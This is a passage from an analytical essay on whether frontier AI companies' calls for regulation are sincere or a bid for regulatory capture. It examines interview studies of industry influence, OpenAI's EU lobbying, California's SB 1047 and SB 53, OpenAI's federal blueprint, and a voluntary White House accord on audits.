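Sacks does not support a treaty, but he proposed a similar test of sincerity. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they refused until they got the regulations they wanted, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The usual answer is that each company would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes the employees' letter of July 2026 as a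 sign that the industry recognises this problem.

Who is right depends on how large the lead is. If Sacks is right that the two companies are far ahead and pulling away, they could wait for months without losing their lead, and competition is a poor excuse for not waiting. The excuse is much better if a Chinese company is close behind, as Moonshot seemed to be with Kimi K3. Either way, Altman partly abandoned the excuse when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work on shared safety requirements.

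### Can all four accusations be right?

Ng and LeCun assume that the licences would take effect and be expensive enough to ruin start-ups, while anyone who calls a global agency a safe request assumes that governments will never create it. These criticisms cannot both be right about the same institution, but they could both be right about different proposals. A company might want a national licence because it would hurt small rivals, and a global agency because it would never be created.

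Critics also disagree about superintelligence. If it is a distraction, as LeCun thinks, it hardly matters that safety tests would let companies keep trying to build it, but Coxon considers that the most important fact about the tests. "The proposals are self-interested" therefore covers several different claims, and it doesn't become stronger as more critics agree with it. For example, when a company fights a licensing bill, it looks more likely to be stalling but much less likely to want the licence as protection from competitors.

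### What studies of capture have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, about industry influence on American AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society groups, and four with European and British ones. The researchers did not contact anyone working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the experts remained anonymous so they could speak freely.

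The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Form of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
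| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said that the idea of barriers to entry through regulation "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of computing already keeps small companies out. The other thought AI developers had no reason to protect their market yet, because they had not successfully commercialised their products.

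That last reason no longer holds, because by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf. The point about billion-dollar training runs is also weaker now, at least where a rival can use distillation to build a strong model for much less.

According to one former congressional staffer, a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would have little more to spend while its competitors had to catch up. Karpf says the same of Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that the company has already introduced. However, a company that is sincere about safety would behave the same way, since it would adopt the measures it believes in and then ask others to adopt them.

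Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured at that point, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Their sample was small and not random, and the counts measure what experts considered important, not how often companies succeeded. Capture of an international body might also look very different. The study is best read as informed opinion from early 2024, before any general-purpose AI law was in force in the United States or Europe.

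In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture and count 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from their own collection and 75 from Reuters' coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common justification for these instances, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

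The total is less impressive than it sounds. Two people labelled each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common, though they later resolved their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered greatly, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues also count lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it leads to a bad policy, and say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

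Even so, both studies suggest that the industry mostly pushes for less regulation, which counts against Ng and LeCun's argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competitors in recent decades. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so the opposite claim would have helped its case.

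### The case for the companies

The simplest reply to Ng is that the proposals exempt most of the developers he wants to protect. OpenAI's 2023 post, for example, exempted those below a threshold. Smith also told the Senate in September 2023 that licences must not be so hard to get that only a few major companies can have them, according to a hearing summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023). These assurances help, but they will help less as training gets cheaper and small developers cross the threshold.

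Some of the people involved also worried about AI long before there was much money in it. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI. Google promised that same year to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. These worries are hard to explain as a plan to protect products that did not exist. But Google later dropped its promise, which shows that a sincere early concern can still give way when a company has more to lose.

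Company leaders also sometimes say things that are bad for business. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A lawyer suing OpenAI could use that sentence against the company. But it hurt Pachocki less than it might have, because it applied equally to every competitor.

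Many experts outside the companies want some of the same things. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, along with more than 30,000 other people. They also took part in the Senate forum for which Ng wrote his statement. Bengio has since gone further than the companies, telling the Security Council that the AI race was a choice. Ng replies that non-profits raise money by frightening donors and that individuals earn speaking fees, though he accepts that some of those who warn of disaster are sincere. But if a speaking fee were enough to discredit Bengio, Ng would be even less credible because of his investment fund, and there would be no one left to consult.

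Examining the proposal itself is usually more productive, since a self-interested company can still propose a good policy. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects to the plan because it relies on evaluators the government does not empower. That objection does not depend on Amodei's motives, and Congress could meet it by giving the evaluators legal authority.

### How to tell sincere advocacy from strategy

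A company's motives still matter when its proposal is vague, because the company will help fill in the details, and when it asks for trust until a law exists. The best evidence of those motives is conduct that would be against the interests of an insincere company.

Another speech about the IAEA should change few people's minds about whether an AI company is sincere, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If 80% of sincere companies and 60% of strategic ones would call for a global agency, hearing the call should raise that person's confidence in the company's sincerity only from 50% to 57%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of strategic ones would support a national law that cost them a lot of money, seeing that support should raise it from 50% to 86%.

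Since the accusations differ, so does the evidence that would help to settle them.

| Accusation | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to burden small rivals | It supports licences and reporting duties, and resists exemptions for small or open developers | It accepts duties that fall mainly on the largest companies |
| It wants to distract from present harm | It warns about superintelligence while fighting rules on data, labour and privacy | It supports liability for products already on sale |
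| It wants a global body because that delays national law | It praises a treaty and opposes the bill under debate at home | It backs national penalties before other countries act |
| It offers tests so that it can keep building | It welcomes evaluators but names no model that it will delay | It accepts a limit with a number, a date and outside verification |

Ng's proposal would be a useful test of his accusation. He wants transparency rules that grow with a company's reach, so that the maker of a chatbot with 100 million users would have to disclose far more than the maker of one with 100 users. Large AI companies could not use such a rule to shut out smaller competitors, because they would carry most of the burden themselves. Karpf suggests another test when he observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which will bring in investors who expect growth.

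A single decision is weak evidence of a company's motives. A company may oppose a bill because it would be costly or because it is badly written, and it will probably give the second reason publicly in both cases. Its motives are clearer if it proposes amendments that would fix the problem it complains of, and then either supports or opposes the amended bill. What it tells legislators privately is better evidence still, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

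## What the companies supported and opposed in actual laws

Some of what OpenAI privately told legislators about the EU's AI Act has become public. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The main one is a white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

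The Act imposes its strictest duties, such as transparency and human oversight, on AI for "high-risk" uses like sorting job applications. In 2022 European lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk too. Google and Microsoft had lobbied against this because they wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models.

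### What OpenAI asked of the EU

In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked for four changes:

- The draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI wanted to delete that exception. Developers would instead have to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it.
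- An amendment would have made a system high-risk if its text could pass for a person's. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's rules about labelling AI-generated content.
- A developer that changed its system substantially would need a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that made the system safer, and to require developers to reverse them if they did harm.
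- Some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, would no longer count as high-risk.

OpenAI's first objection was a good one, because under the draft a developer could lose its exemption by looking for misuse and finding it, but could keep it by never looking. Lawmakers could have fixed this by requiring every developer to look for misuse, without exempting anyone. OpenAI's wording instead left developers largely to judge their own precautions. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that it amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

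The dispute was about safety standards and assessments of products already on sale. None of OpenAI's requests concerned a licence of the kind Altman later proposed or a limit on development.

The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment on human-sounding text. It put powerful general models in a separate category with fewer duties. Those duties included risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. But Google and Microsoft had wanted much the same, so the documents don't show that OpenAI's paper caused the changes.

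Parliament's text was not the final law either. According to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, the finished Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk but does give their developers duties. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower category for the most capable models, whose developers must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

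OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data, citing its obligations under Article 53 of the Act. It must meet these obligations as long as it sells in Europe. In May 2023, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" there if it could not comply, but he soon said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI told Perrigo that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported their goal of safe AI. The timing also helps the company a little, since the white paper was written before ChatGPT's release and cannot show that Altman was insincere the following May. But he publicly criticized the Act in the same month that he testified to the Senate. Wanting strict rules only for future systems is a consistent position, but critics who call superintelligence a distraction would also expect the company to take it, so the EU record cannot settle who is right.

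### A California bill that asked for less than Altman had

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law on the kind of system that Altman had said he wanted to regulate. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the June version, which lawmakers later amended.

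Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

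Most of these provisions resembled something that OpenAI or Microsoft had asked for a year earlier.

| SB 1047 in June 2024 | Closest company proposal of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Developers assess dangerous models before release | Altman's safety tests |
| Accredited outside auditors certify compliance from 2028 | Altman's independent audits |
| Operators of large computing clusters identify customers who could train a covered model | Microsoft's "know your customer" rules for data centres |
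| Developers can shut down models they control | Microsoft's "safety brakes", for AI that runs critical infrastructure |
| No licence | Licences, from both Altman and Microsoft |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that SB 1047 created no licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain size. Developers would also choose their own tests. In these respects the bill was milder than what Altman had recommended to the US Senate. However, a court could order a shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

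The thresholds were also lenient. The rules on customers covered only clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example of a training run. The 30,000 chips in that example had a capacity of 3 × 10^19, so their operator would have had no duty to ask who was renting them, even though the run passed 10^26 operations in total.

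A model was covered only if it passed both the compute and the cost threshold, so falling prices would also have exempted some developers. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $110 million one year and $55 million the next, a developer who did the run in the second year would be exempt, even with an equally large model. The cost threshold protected start-ups, but it would have become a weakness once dangerous models were cheap to train.

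### How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the company supported the aim of safe development but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

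The point about expertise is the strongest. A state agency would struggle to judge whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The threat that companies would leave California is much weaker, because the bill covered any company doing business there. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus before the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it never happened.

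Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons, but did not say the tests or audits were badly designed. He also proposed no amendments in the letter, although OpenAI had been talking to Wiener's staff for months and may have suggested some privately.

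Kwon also listed federal measures that OpenAI supported: President Biden's executive order on AI, a set of voluntary commitments, and three bills in Congress. As he described them, the bills would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for education about AI. None of the three would have given companies a new duty to test their models.

Google also opposed SB 1047, telling lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. That argument is about competition between places, so it would carry less weight against a national or international rule. Hassabis's 2026 plan for compulsory release tests is stricter than the bill his parent company opposed, but he proposed it in a personal essay.

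Microsoft's position is less clear. One of its lobbyists told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. The Markup mentions a lengthy Microsoft letter to lawmakers but doesn't quote it. Microsoft's neutrality is a little surprising because the bill's duties for cluster operators closely followed the company's own licensing proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories called those duties "extremely intrusive and industry-killing" when they asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. This gave Microsoft a good opportunity to defend such rules if it still wanted them.

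Trade associations voiced some positions that companies preferred not to voice themselves. Lovely reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. But membership is weak evidence of a company's own view. Anthropic, for example, offered to support the bill if lawmakers made extensive changes. Mainly, it wanted them to drop most enforcement before any harm occurred and instead hold a developer liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted to remove the new state division that would review companies' compliance.

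Safety groups were disappointed, with some reason, because liability after a catastrophe does little for the victims. Still, lawmakers made some changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Anthropic had stated its objections and accepted a binding law once lawmakers met some of them. OpenAI and Google never came to support the bill.

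The Legislature passed SB 1047 in late August. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September. Several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, so it is impossible to say how much the companies' letters influenced the veto.

### Was the objection only to state law?

OpenAI's defence of its position on SB 1047 depends on its preference for a federal law. Wiener said he would also prefer one, but he did not expect Congress to act. Kwon's argument weakened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that Kwon had cited as evidence of federal progress. The country still had no binding federal rules for frontier models.

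In his Senate testimony of May 2025, Altman rejected compulsory vetting before release, which would have meant testing and perhaps licensing. Conflicting state laws don't explain this position either, because Congress could have imposed vetting nationwide. He may have worried about losing ground to China, or thought current models too weak to need vetting. His answer would also fit a company that simply disliked regulation.

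California legislators tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The bill no longer required audits when Newsom signed it that September. The law requires developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

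The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that SB 53 would have developers define their own safety protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". This allows developers to make only modest commitments. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and its governor insisted on changes that brought the act closer to California's law. This somewhat weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since New York had largely copied California.

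### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

In 2024 Kwon wanted the federal government to act first, but by June 2026 OpenAI was praising the state laws. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for Congress to build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and the federal government then adopts them.

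Under the blueprint, large developers could not opt out of hiring an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the rules and their own safety frameworks. They would also have to protect unreleased models from theft and report serious incidents, and they would face "enforceable consequences" if they failed to comply. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

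The tests would be compulsory, but CAISI would have no power to stop a release. OpenAI writes that its role should be to evaluate models and recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model, even if it had failed the tests. In 2023 Altman had asked for a stronger agency, one that could take away a company's licence. Publicity might still deter a careless release, especially if customers could sue afterwards.

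OpenAI also wants a deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty". Suppose the law allowed 30 days, an evaluation took 20, and CAISI had one team. If two companies submitted models on the same day, the team would finish the second on day 40, ten days after its developer could have released it. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline, because an underfunded agency could otherwise hold up every new model by doing nothing. But the deadline would also let Congress make a compulsory test optional by cutting CAISI's budget.

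That same month, the government gave an example of what a power to block deployment might look like. After its export-control order disabled Anthropic's strongest models, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, Axios reports. The model became public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. OpenAI thus accepted a restriction on deployment that its blueprint would not have let CAISI impose. It did so to avoid the same outcome as Anthropic, so its agreement is weak evidence of whether it would support such a power in law.

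The blueprint is better than its critics might expect in two respects. It would require periodic assessments of models that companies use internally and of how much AI is speeding up AI development, so inspectors would not have to wait for a release. It also says the law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility. This partly answers David Sacks's suspicion that companies want official approval to protect them from lawsuits, although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection.

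OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks once Congress has passed all of it. How much the public would lose depends on what the federal law contains. If Congress kept the audits and penalties, companies would have one demanding set of rules to follow. States could not restore those measures if Congress removed them but kept the override. OpenAI says the state laws should be a foundation, not an "endpoint", but it would be easier to judge whether the company means this if Congress offered it the override without the audits and penalties.

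OpenAI's blueprint suggests that a network of national AI safety institutes could develop shared methods for measuring progress. Over time, these methods could help governments assess whether "agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". States would then be able to verify each other's safety measures, but not compliance with a limit on development. The blueprint says that democratic governments should make decisions about the pace of AI, using information from CAISI, but it doesn't propose a pace or a power to enforce one.

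### Compulsory rules and a voluntary accord

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The same day, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. The laws fit the blueprint's call for outside auditors who follow common standards. If Congress passes a weaker audit rule than California's, they could also become an early test of the blueprint's call for federal law to override state law.

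Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a much softer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

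The accord covers audits and contains no licence or limit. An auditor can see what the company agrees to show. If the company withholds a document or ignores a finding, the auditor can resign or complain, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to demand the document or a remedy. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company that failed to comply with audit rules would face legal consequences.

A company can consistently sign the accord and call for binding rules, since it can adopt a practice before a law requires it. OpenAI had written in June that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". But until a law requires audits, the signatories are free to dismiss their auditors.
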